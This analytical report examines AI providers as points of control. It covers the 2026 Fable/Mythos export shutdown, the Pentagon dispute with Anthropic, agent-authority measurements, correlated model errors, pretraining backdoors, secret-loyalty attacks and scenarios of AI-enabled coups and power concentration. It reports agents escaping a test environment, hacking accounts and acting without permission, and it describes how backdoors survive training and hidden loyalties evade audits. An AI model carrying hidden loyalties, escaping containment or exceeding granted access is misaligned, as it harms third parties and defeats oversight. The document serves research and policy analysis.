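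Anthropic later gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with the report can check it. If the tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers only what they could already get from other models.

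Commerce has defended its decision without publishing its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the department had relied on its own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that other departments hadn't reviewed the letter and didn't need to.

#### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a license for particular exports and takes effect immediately. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal bases for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation covers exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

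Lawyers have questioned almost every part of this reasoning. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It also treated using a model on Anthropic's servers as an export, although it had concluded in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software isn't an export. It then applied a rule about military intelligence in certain countries to every foreigner.

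Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might defend treating remote use as an export. Someone who asks a model enough questions can train another model on the answers (distillation), so giving access might amount to handing over the technology. But the same regulations let companies release a program's object code, the version a computer runs, to foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis at least plausible, because some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled information.

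Anthropic could apply for a license, but it had little prospect of a quick court hearing, because the 2018 law exempts export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency actions. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already written to the department to ask what criteria it would use to restore access and who would decide (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

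#### How access returned

On June 26, Commerce exempted a list of approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies could then use Mythos, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day, 19 days after the letter. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

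By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It works more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also promised the government early access to powerful new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and significant computing power for testing. Anthropic describes these commitments as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals, so it is unclear which, if any, the government required.

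#### What customers lost

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, but that is the number who could use the model, and far fewer may have done so. Fable had been out for only three days, so few firms can have rebuilt important work around it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, as did competitors' models.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that software that automatically adopts the latest model might be calling Fable without anyone having chosen it. A firm could redirect those calls to Opus 4.8, but might first need to test the replacement and check what the firm had promised its clients. The suspended models were probably hardest to replace in security work, for which organizations had specifically wanted Mythos. CEPA, a think tank, argues that the shutdown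 hurt the people defending computer systems and helped Chinese competitors.

This evidence consists of legal advice, complaints and one lawsuit, none of which measures lost hours or revenue. It can't show how dependent customers are on Anthropic, because the government withdrew a new product and left the older ones running. Disabling Opus 4.8 as well would have been a much harder test of that dependence.

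Some users also complained that the restored Fable refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout* in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocked harmless requests more often and sent them to Opus 4.8. Pressure on one company therefore changed how the product worked for all its customers, including Americans, whom the letter did not cover.

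### The dispute with the Department of War

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had fought the government over a model that the company could not switch off. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, uses versions of Claude that run on other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms allowed many military uses but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead.

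The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI could do. On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would treat it as a danger to national security. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which would treat it as essential, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

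Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even unrelated business. At least a dozen agencies moved to drop Claude, some of them that day. Anthropic received the formal designation on March 4 and had 30 days to appeal.

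#### Who should set the limits

The department argues that a supplier shouldn't set military policy, because voters can't remove a company's executives as they can the government that fights a war. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time for an exception to its rules, which would be a serious defect in a tool meant for combat. He also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a vendor the military depends on creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses.

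Anthropic argues that the department could have bought from someone else. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers. The fear of sabotage also had little basis. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after deployment. Anthropic's two restrictions were promises in a contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them.

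On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a proper hearing and misused the supply-chain law. She also wrote that the department was free to choose its own AI vendor. Her ruling is compatible with the principle that suppliers shouldn't set military policy, since a government can reject a supplier's terms without trying to ruin the company. But the freedom to choose a vendor helps a government less when only one company can supply the product it needs.

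#### The second case

Hegseth had also excluded Claude under another statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic had to challenge that exclusion separately in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

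On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's conclusion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority had emphasized AI's unpredictability (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). One of them, Neomi Rao, called Claude "a fundamental black box". That description fits every large AI model, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than the others in this respect. The argument for excluding Anthropic alone therefore has to rest mainly on whether the vendor can be trusted. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens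 the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will. As of November, Anthropic had won its case against the broader measures but remained excluded under the 2018 law.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

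The government restricted OpenAI's next model without issuing an order. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of "trusted partners" whose names it had shared with officials. It said the government had asked for the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

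Customers waited about two weeks for a new product and could keep using OpenAI's earlier models. An executive order of June 2 had set out a voluntary system for government testing before release, explicitly without a licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress argues that the system is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That is a reasonable inference, but OpenAI may also have wanted good relations with the government or shared its concerns. OpenAI and its customers had no formal decision to appeal.

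### Cut-offs that companies decided on

Companies have also withdrawn access for commercial, legal and ethical reasons. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most direct access to Claude models for Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company got less than five days' notice. Anthropic said it had limited computing power and preferred lasting partnerships. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd "to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

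Windsurf bought some Claude capacity from other hosts, offered Google's Gemini at a discount and let users connect with their own Anthropic keys. The sale to OpenAI fell through in July. Days later, Cognition, another AI company, bought Windsurf and announced that the tool again had full access to Claude. Anthropic had used its position against a competitor, but in its public explanations it named no condition that Windsurf could have met to keep its access.

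Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries and is about 49% owned by the Russian company Rosneft. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025, and a few days later Microsoft suspended its email and Teams accounts. Nayara said it had received no warning and had lost access to its own data, despite paying in full for its licenses. It also said that Microsoft had acted on its own interpretation of the sanctions, and that they didn't bind an Indian company.

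Nayara moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider, and sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the service within days, before the court decided whether the company had been entitled to suspend it. Losing office software was disruptive, but the refinery kept running.

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defense ministry. *The Guardian* and two partner outlets had reported in August that the military intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and its review found evidence that supported parts of the reporting. Microsoft could enforce its terms because it ran the service on its own machines, unlike Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. But *The Guardian* also reported that the unit had already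 moved the data and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud, in which case Microsoft's decision did not end the surveillance.

| Case | Who decided | Notice | Number affected | Substitutes | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable and Mythos, 2026 | Commerce Department; Anthropic extended the ban to all users | Reportedly 90 minutes | Up to hundreds of millions, by Anthropic's figure | Opus 4.8 and competitors' models; weaker for Mythos | License application or lawsuit |
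| Claude in the US government, 2026 | President Trump and Secretary Hegseth | Three-day ultimatum; up to six months to phase out | At least a dozen agencies, plus contractors | Other AI vendors | 30 days to appeal; two court cases |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Announced at launch | Everyone outside a small group of partners | Earlier OpenAI models | No order to appeal |
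| Windsurf, 2025 | Anthropic | Less than five days | Hundreds of thousands of daily users | Gemini, other hosts of Claude, users' own keys | No formal route made public |
| Nayara, 2025 | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | None, according to Nayara | One company | Rediff for email | Delhi High Court; service returned before a ruling |
| Israeli defense unit, 2025 | Microsoft | Weeks, counting from its public review | One unit | Reportedly Amazon's cloud | None made public |

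### AI companies as chokepoints for the state

The American cases fit the argument of Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, published shortly before the Fable shutdown. It starts from Farrell and Newman's idea that states can exploit the hubs of a network. It claims that the second Trump administration increasingly governs by controlling such hubs, which lets it reward allies, punish enemies and set rules without going through Congress. Leading AI companies may cooperate because helping to write the rules and choose the "trusted partners" who get new models first can let them keep smaller competitors out.

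The Fable case shows how little the government has to do to cut off a model hosted by a single company. One letter affected every user in the world, and Commerce didn't have to find or persuade any of them. If thousands of organizations had been running their own copies, Commerce would have had to pursue each one. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was saying fairly openly that the bureau could use the same power to get companies to cooperate with a voluntary system.

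Defenders of emergency powers reply that someone must be able to withdraw a dangerous model quickly. They point out that governments already ground unsafe aircraft and recall medicines, and they argue that private companies shouldn't decide alone what risks everyone else must take. Critics of the shutdown accept much of this. Transformer argues that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, and the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Amodei had called for a power to block unsafe models days before the letter arrived, and Anthropic had advertised how dangerous Mythos could be. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who said the company had supplied the legal case against itself.

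The disagreement is therefore mostly about how the government should use such a power. An aviation regulator that grounds an aircraft normally identifies the defect and explains what the manufacturer must do before the aircraft can fly again. Commerce's letter gave Anthropic no detailed reasons, and the department published no standard for judging the next model. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that all software has vulnerabilities, so a power to withdraw a model whenever someone finds a vulnerability would have no obvious limit. In its favor, Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had addressed the reported problem.

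A good way to tell safety regulation from political punishment is to see how the government treats the same flaw in a favored company's model. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, which suggests they singled Anthropic out. The delay to GPT-5.6 is evidence against this, because the government also held back a model from a competitor with better political connections, though through a request and for less time.

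### Stopping a service and directing a customer

In all these cases except GPT-5.6, someone withdrew a service that customers already had, sometimes within hours. There is much less evidence that anyone used the threat of withdrawal to control what customers did. Microsoft's action against the Israeli unit came closest, but the unit reportedly took its data elsewhere. Anthropic tried to limit what the Department of War did with Claude, and the department dropped Claude. Nayara went to court and found another email provider.

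The government was more successful at directing the providers. After the shutdown, Anthropic added a classifier and promised closer cooperation, and OpenAI delayed a launch. Anthropic had resisted in February, when the government threatened its business with the military and with government contractors. In June it faced criminal penalties and the loss of its newest products everywhere, and it complied the same evening. A government that can direct a provider may also be able to influence the provider's customers indirectly. The changes to Fable did this by blocking some coding requests, but that is much less control than telling a business whom to pay or hire.

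Public cases probably understate how often threats work. These disputes became known because somebody refused, sued or lost a service that many people used. If a provider privately told a customer to change its behavior or lose access, and the customer agreed, neither would have much reason to announce it. Interviews with the staff who negotiate these contracts, or their correspondence disclosed under court order, would be better evidence than news reports. Most of the customers in these cases could also switch suppliers fairly quickly. A threat would probably work better against a firm that could no longer manage without its AI agents, and none of these cases involved such a firm.

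## Experiments and tests: what agents can do with the access they hold

A firm's settings may require an agent to get permission for an action even though the agent has another way to get the same result. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures authority by outcomes. For each outcome, such as a payment reaching a client's account, it identifies which groups of people, AI agents or both could bring it about together.

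### A payment that needs two people

Suppose a firm pays an invoice only after a clerk enters the payment and a manager approves it. Chen and colleagues call such a pair a minimal sufficient coalition, a group that can produce the outcome but couldn't if any member left.

The firm then connects an agent to both accounts, giving it the clerk's token and the manager's token. The agent can now enter a payment and approve it by itself. The payment software still requires two approvals, and its log still shows two. The clerk and the manager can still pay invoices together as before, but the firm has lost its protection against a single bad decision.

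The method has three measures:

- System authority is the share of outcomes that the system can bring about at all. In the example, it doesn't change.
- Authority separation is the smallest number of participants that an outcome requires, averaged over all achievable outcomes. It falls from two to one.
- Principal authority measures each participant's own power. A participant scores 1 for an outcome it can produce alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner and 1/3 if it needs two. The clerk and the manager score 1/2 each, before and after. The agent scores 1.

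### 599 outcomes and three coding agents

Chen and colleagues applied these measures to OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode, all agents that write code and run commands on a computer. They listed 599 outcomes, including reading private files, changing who has access to an account and deploying software. They checked each outcome under 13 configurations of the three products, using simulated systems and made-up credentials. The table gives results for ten of the configurations.

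| Configuration | One participant is enough | Two needed | Three needed | Not achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, with approval by a person or a model | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| Gemini, Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 |
| Gemini, Default with model review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 |
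| Gemini, Yolo with model review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 |
| Gemini, Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 |

Switching Codex to Full Access adds only two outcomes to the 597 already achievable, but it raises the share that the agent can achieve alone from 53% to 100%. A buyer who compared only which outcomes each mode can achieve would miss this difference.

The name of a mode can also be misleading. OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from editing files in the ordinary way, but it matched Build mode on every outcome because the agent's other tools could produce the same results. Gemini's Plan mode, by contrast, removes the general tool for running commands, and the number of achievable outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

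Adding agents can copy authority or divide it. A Codex agent's helpers inherit its permissions, so in the modes that require approval each helper scores 0.764, the same as the main agent. OpenCode's Explore helper, meant only for looking through code, scored 0.896, as high as its main agent. Gemini's helpers varied more: one matched the main agent in most modes, one could do little more than read, and one couldn't achieve any of the outcomes. By contrast, requiring a reviewing model's consent in Gemini's Yolo mode cut the main agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468. A firm that adds five helpers may therefore have five more agents that can act alone and no additional check on any of them.

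The results apply to particular versions of three products, and the tests count every outcome equally, however harmful. They show what an agent could do but not how often it would do it. The researchers supplied the approvals themselves, so the tests can't show whether a reviewer would stop a bad request. The researchers note that people approve most of the permission requests they see.

Agents can also obtain access that nobody gave them. *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped a closed environment, broke into the AI-sharing site Hugging Face and used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on online services. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how, in the same month, agents in one of its cybersecurity tests acted without permission against real people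 and organizations. Neither group of agents was working for customers, so these incidents are better evidence of what models can do with access than of what happens when customers' access accumulates.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Chen and colleagues count a reviewing model as a separate participant even if it would make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews. But a second model adds a check only if it can catch some of the first model's mistakes.

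The theory behind this concern predates AI agents. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. Both may sensibly choose the algorithm and end up with worse hires than if neither had used it.

A small example, calculated with one of the ranking models they discuss, shows how. Two firms hire in random order from three applicants, one of whom is excellent and two of whom are worth nothing to either firm. Each firm's recruiters rank the excellent applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 61% of the time.

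| What the firms use | First firm's chance of the excellent hire | Second firm's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| Only the first uses the algorithm | 46.5% | 43.0% |
| Both use the algorithm | 43.9% | 43.9% |

A firm is better off using the algorithm whatever its competitor does. But when both firms use it, they share its mistakes. If the algorithm ranks an excellent applicant last, neither firm hires that person, whereas a second team of recruiters might have noticed the error.

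The loss here is only 0.3 percentage points, and it disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters. Raghavan has since taken a milder view, concluding with Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that relying on one algorithm is less of a problem than critics have supposed. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring model and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

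Those papers concern a single shared algorithm. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different models also make the same mistakes, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average on one leaderboard (71 models) and 42% on the other (349 models). If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time.

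More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by only two to seven percentage points, after controlling for accuracy and other features. Buying from a different company therefore removes only a small part of the overlap in errors.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with up to 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% received none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. In a version where each firm could hire only one person, sharing a model helped the applicants who found work, because the top-ranked applicants received several offers and could choose among them.

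#### Hard questions or shared blind spots

Even unrelated models would tend to miss the same hard questions. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the same leaderboards, accounting for each question's difficulty. Most of the unexplained agreement between models disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected.

But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot that all the models share looks like a hard question. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement almost vanished, although those models probably have a lot in common. The excess returned as they added other companies' models for comparison. The data don't show whether the models share blind spots or just get the same hard questions wrong.

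The two causes often have the same result for a customer, who will pay a forged invoice that deceives both models whether the forgery was hard to detect or the models learned the same flaw. The cause matters when the customer chooses a remedy, because an employee may easily spot a forgery that is hard only for AI models to detect.

More recent work suggests that some pairs of models share fewer errors than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compressed the written answers of 38 models in pairs, much as a computer compresses files. If the combined text takes little more space than one answer alone, the two models probably write in similar patterns. They then tested the same models on ten unrelated sets of questions. After correction for chance, the 20% of pairs with the most different patterns had about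 half as much shared error as the 20% with the most similar patterns. The relationship was fairly weak once they allowed for ability and similarity of meaning, and even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would predict.

### What a second supplier protects against

Suppose a firm has one supplier's agent propose payments and another supplier's model check them, and each is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. With three equally likely wrong answers, they choose the same one a third of the time, so about 0.3% of payments are wrong and still pass the check. Suppose instead that the second model fails in half the cases where the first does, and that they then agree 60% of the time. About 3% of payments are then wrong and pass, nine times as many. The second model still catches about 70% of the first's errors, but the firm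 would expect it to catch about 97% if the errors were independent.

Studies that actually combined models also find a partial benefit. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026) found that teams of models from several vendors beat single-vendor teams on most measures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a software study in which combining models made programs more reliable, but the gain was less than half what it would have been if the models' errors were independent.

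Combining models can be less accurate than using the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time and often outvoted those that were right.

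An organization that buys from two AI suppliers for safety should decide which danger it wants to guard against. A second supplier can help during an outage or a cut-off if the two don't share infrastructure, but it also adds another place from which someone could steal access tokens. To learn how well a second supplier protects against errors, the organization would have to test both models on its own past cases and count how often both fail on the same case.

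### Behavior planted before a model's release

Someone could also deliberately make models fail together, for example by planting backdoors. A backdoor is behavior that appears only when the model's input contains a certain trigger, so the model performs normally in ordinary tests. One way to plant a backdoor is to put misleading documents into the public web text that developers use for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

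Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that poisoning a large model takes about as many documents as poisoning a small one. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, which would be impractical for large models. The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to poison a model of any size tested, though 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

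The backdoor planted in those models was harmless, since the trigger only made them produce gibberish. In another test with a different backdoor, further training on clean text gradually weakened it. Developers normally do a lot of further training to turn a model into an agent, so it was unclear whether a backdoor would last.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, put deliberately contaminated models through a complete and otherwise clean training process. The backdoor survived in the finished agents, which could take an action the researchers had chosen in advance. The agents scored about the same as clean models on ordinary benchmarks. The effect was stronger in larger models, but the largest had only four billion parameters.

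Planted behavior can also be more flexible than a fixed response to a trigger. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave small models a hidden loyalty to one politician. Outside testers rarely detected it unless they knew which politician the models favored.

A backdoored model would be the counterpart of a corrupted software update like the one at SolarWinds. The model is altered during training, and the developer then releases it under its own name. In both cases, customers receive the real product through the usual channel, and checking where it came from doesn't reveal the problem. Every agent that uses the model would acquire the backdoored behavior at once, and could carry it out with whatever access tokens its customer has given it.

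AI models differ from SolarWinds' software in two important ways. Engineers can compare a finished program with its source code, but a model's weights have no readable original to check them against. However, a provider that hosts a model can replace it for all customers at once, while SolarWinds' customers had to clean their own machines. Copies that customers have downloaded would remain in use until each customer replaced them.

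No existing defense is complete. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner identified 36 of 41 contaminated models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The scanner works mainly on fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context. Lamerton and Roger found that checking the training data helped reveal the hidden loyalty. Customers of a commercial model usually can't see its training data, so they depend on the developer to check it.

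### Testing many organizations at once

Most of these experiments examine one system or organization at a time, which can hide the accumulation of authority. For example, 100 firms might all use the payment rule described earlier for the clerk and the manager. Without agents, 200 people would have to cooperate for all 100 firms to pay the same fraudulent account on the same day. If each firm ran its own agent with both tokens, it would take 100 agents. If one platform ran all the agents, whoever controls the platform could do it alone. In both of the last two cases, a test at a single firm would show only that one participant can make the payment.

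The nearest work is *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which simulates financial markets where many AI agents trade. When the agents received misleading information, their failures coincided, and the market's errors were five to seven times as large as in a baseline with only random noise. Using models from more providers did not address the main cause. The study didn't test how the risk changes with the number of agents, and its traders did not give a common provider access to their accounts.

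A direct experiment could set up 200 simulated firms on an isolated network, each with its own mailbox, accounts, suppliers and customers. Human volunteers would manage the firms and could overrule the agents. The researchers would run the same firms under four arrangements:

1. Each firm runs its own agent and keeps its own tokens.
2. One provider runs all the agents.
3. Four providers each serve 50 firms, using different models.
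4. Four providers each serve 50 firms, using the same model.

In each arrangement, the researchers would introduce the same problems at different times. They would copy one store of tokens and count the accounts it opened. They would shut down one provider (in the first arrangement, one firm's agent) for two weeks and record which firms kept working. In the arrangements with providers, they would also have one provider threaten to cut off any firm that refused to change its delivery company, and count how many gave in. That count would be evidence of whether a provider can direct its customers, which public cases of withdrawn access mostly lack.

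Finally, they would change one model so that its agents favored a particular office supplier whenever two offers were equally good. They would mainly measure how many firms were affected at once, how long it took anyone to notice, and how long the firms took to recover. Some teams would have to work for months without practicing the manual procedures, long enough to forget them.

The results might favor the single provider. If each firm had four such ties a month, one firm would see the favored supplier win four times out of four, which would happen by chance one time in 16. The provider would see it win 800 times out of 800 and could correct every agent the same day. This would help only if the provider looked for the pattern and had not made the change deliberately.

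## Scenario studies: whether accumulated access could become lasting power over society

An experiment with simulated firms could test whether a provider can steer its customers for a few months, but not whether someone might turn that control into power over a country and keep it for decades. Researchers who worry about this write scenarios, which are accounts of how events could unfold, and argue about whether each step is believable. A good scenario shows what an outcome would depend on, but not how likely the outcome is.

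Applied to delegated access, the argument has six steps:

1. Organizations delegate more consequential decisions to AI agents.
2. The access those agents need gathers in a few providers.
3. Organizations lose the staff and skills to work without the agents.
4. Someone gains command of a provider.
5. That person uses the access, and nobody notices in time or is able to stop it.
6. Nobody can reverse the result.

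The whole sequence is less likely than any one step. If each step had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, all six would happen 26% of the time. At 50% per step, the figure would be 1.6%. Nobody has good estimates of the real probabilities, but multiplying them in this way shows why strong evidence of delegation is weak evidence that the last step will happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation alone doesn't establish a permanent loss of human influence, because people may keep the right to decide, the option to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain how all of these would fail.

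### Four accounts and what drives them

*Extreme power concentration*, written by Rose Hadshar for the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, tells the most detailed story. In it, a fictional company, Apex AI, builds a system in 2029 that can do AI research as well as human scientists, and its models improve very quickly. The US government fears losing to China and puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex 60% of the computing power behind American AI, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035, AI systems from Apex and its merger partner draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other members see.

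Apex gets its seats through a lead in AI research. After that, its power comes largely from delegated access, because the council has let one supplier run the systems it uses to understand the world. The rest comes from the automation of labor, which makes AI companies the source of most federal tax revenue. Hadshar calls the economic routes to such an outcome "quite speculative", and the experts she consulted disagree about whether wealth, seizures of power or the manipulation of information matters most.

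*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about the seizure of a state. Coups have always needed cooperative soldiers and officials. The paper describes three ways AI could remove that need: leaders could deploy AI systems loyal to them personally, developers could build in secret loyalties, or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves. Even a small automated force might be enough. 80,000 Hours points out that 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that such coups can succeed if other forces don't intervene. The Effective Altruism Forum post *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos* argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with its strong hacking skills, has already reduced the number of people needed for targeted disruption.

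The secret-loyalty route depends on delegated authority, since a hidden loyalty is useless until an army or ministry gives the system something to control. The important authority in this route is over weapons and command systems. Access to a million office mailboxes would help a plotter gather information and embarrass opponents, but it wouldn't replace soldiers.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power over society without anyone plotting to take it. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. Wages make up about 60% of US national income, and governments depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. If AI does most of this work, a government can fund itself by taxing AI profits, much as some governments fund themselves from oil, and it has less reason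 to educate its citizens or listen to them. The argument depends on delegation to AI but not on concentrated access, so this could happen even with a thousand competing providers.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, offers a way to sort such scenarios. It calls a concentration of power extreme if AI lets a few people acquire power, they use it to disempower a majority, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can challenge it. In one example that comes close to authority accumulation, whoever controls "indispensable AI infrastructure" could dictate terms to the governments and industries that depend on it. Stead and Hobbs list this alongside other routes, such as better models, more chips and military superiority, and don't estimate how likely any of them is.

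| Account | What concentrates power | Role of delegated access | Does anyone plan it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | A lead in AI research and the automation of labor | Central once a government body runs on one company's systems | Partly |
| Davidson and colleagues | Loyal AI systems and exclusive use of the best models | Central for secret loyalties; small for exclusive use | Yes |
| Kulveit and colleagues | The automation of labor and decisions | Central, but it needn't gather in a few providers | No |
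| Stead and Hobbs | Unequal access to models, hardware or the gains from AI | One route among several | Either |

Hadshar wrote one of these accounts, co-wrote another and commented on a draft of Stead and Hobbs's framework, so the three aren't independent and their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

### What the authors offer for each step

Kulveit and colleagues make the best case that delegation will grow. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision will be slower and more expensive than competitors that don't. Employers must also comply with minimum wages, payroll taxes and safety rules that don't apply to software. This pressure is already easy to observe, but it is still unknown how far firms will go in delegating their most important decisions.

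The studies mostly cite market data on concentration. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites the estimated market shares of the three leading model developers. These figures don't show who holds the customers' permissions.

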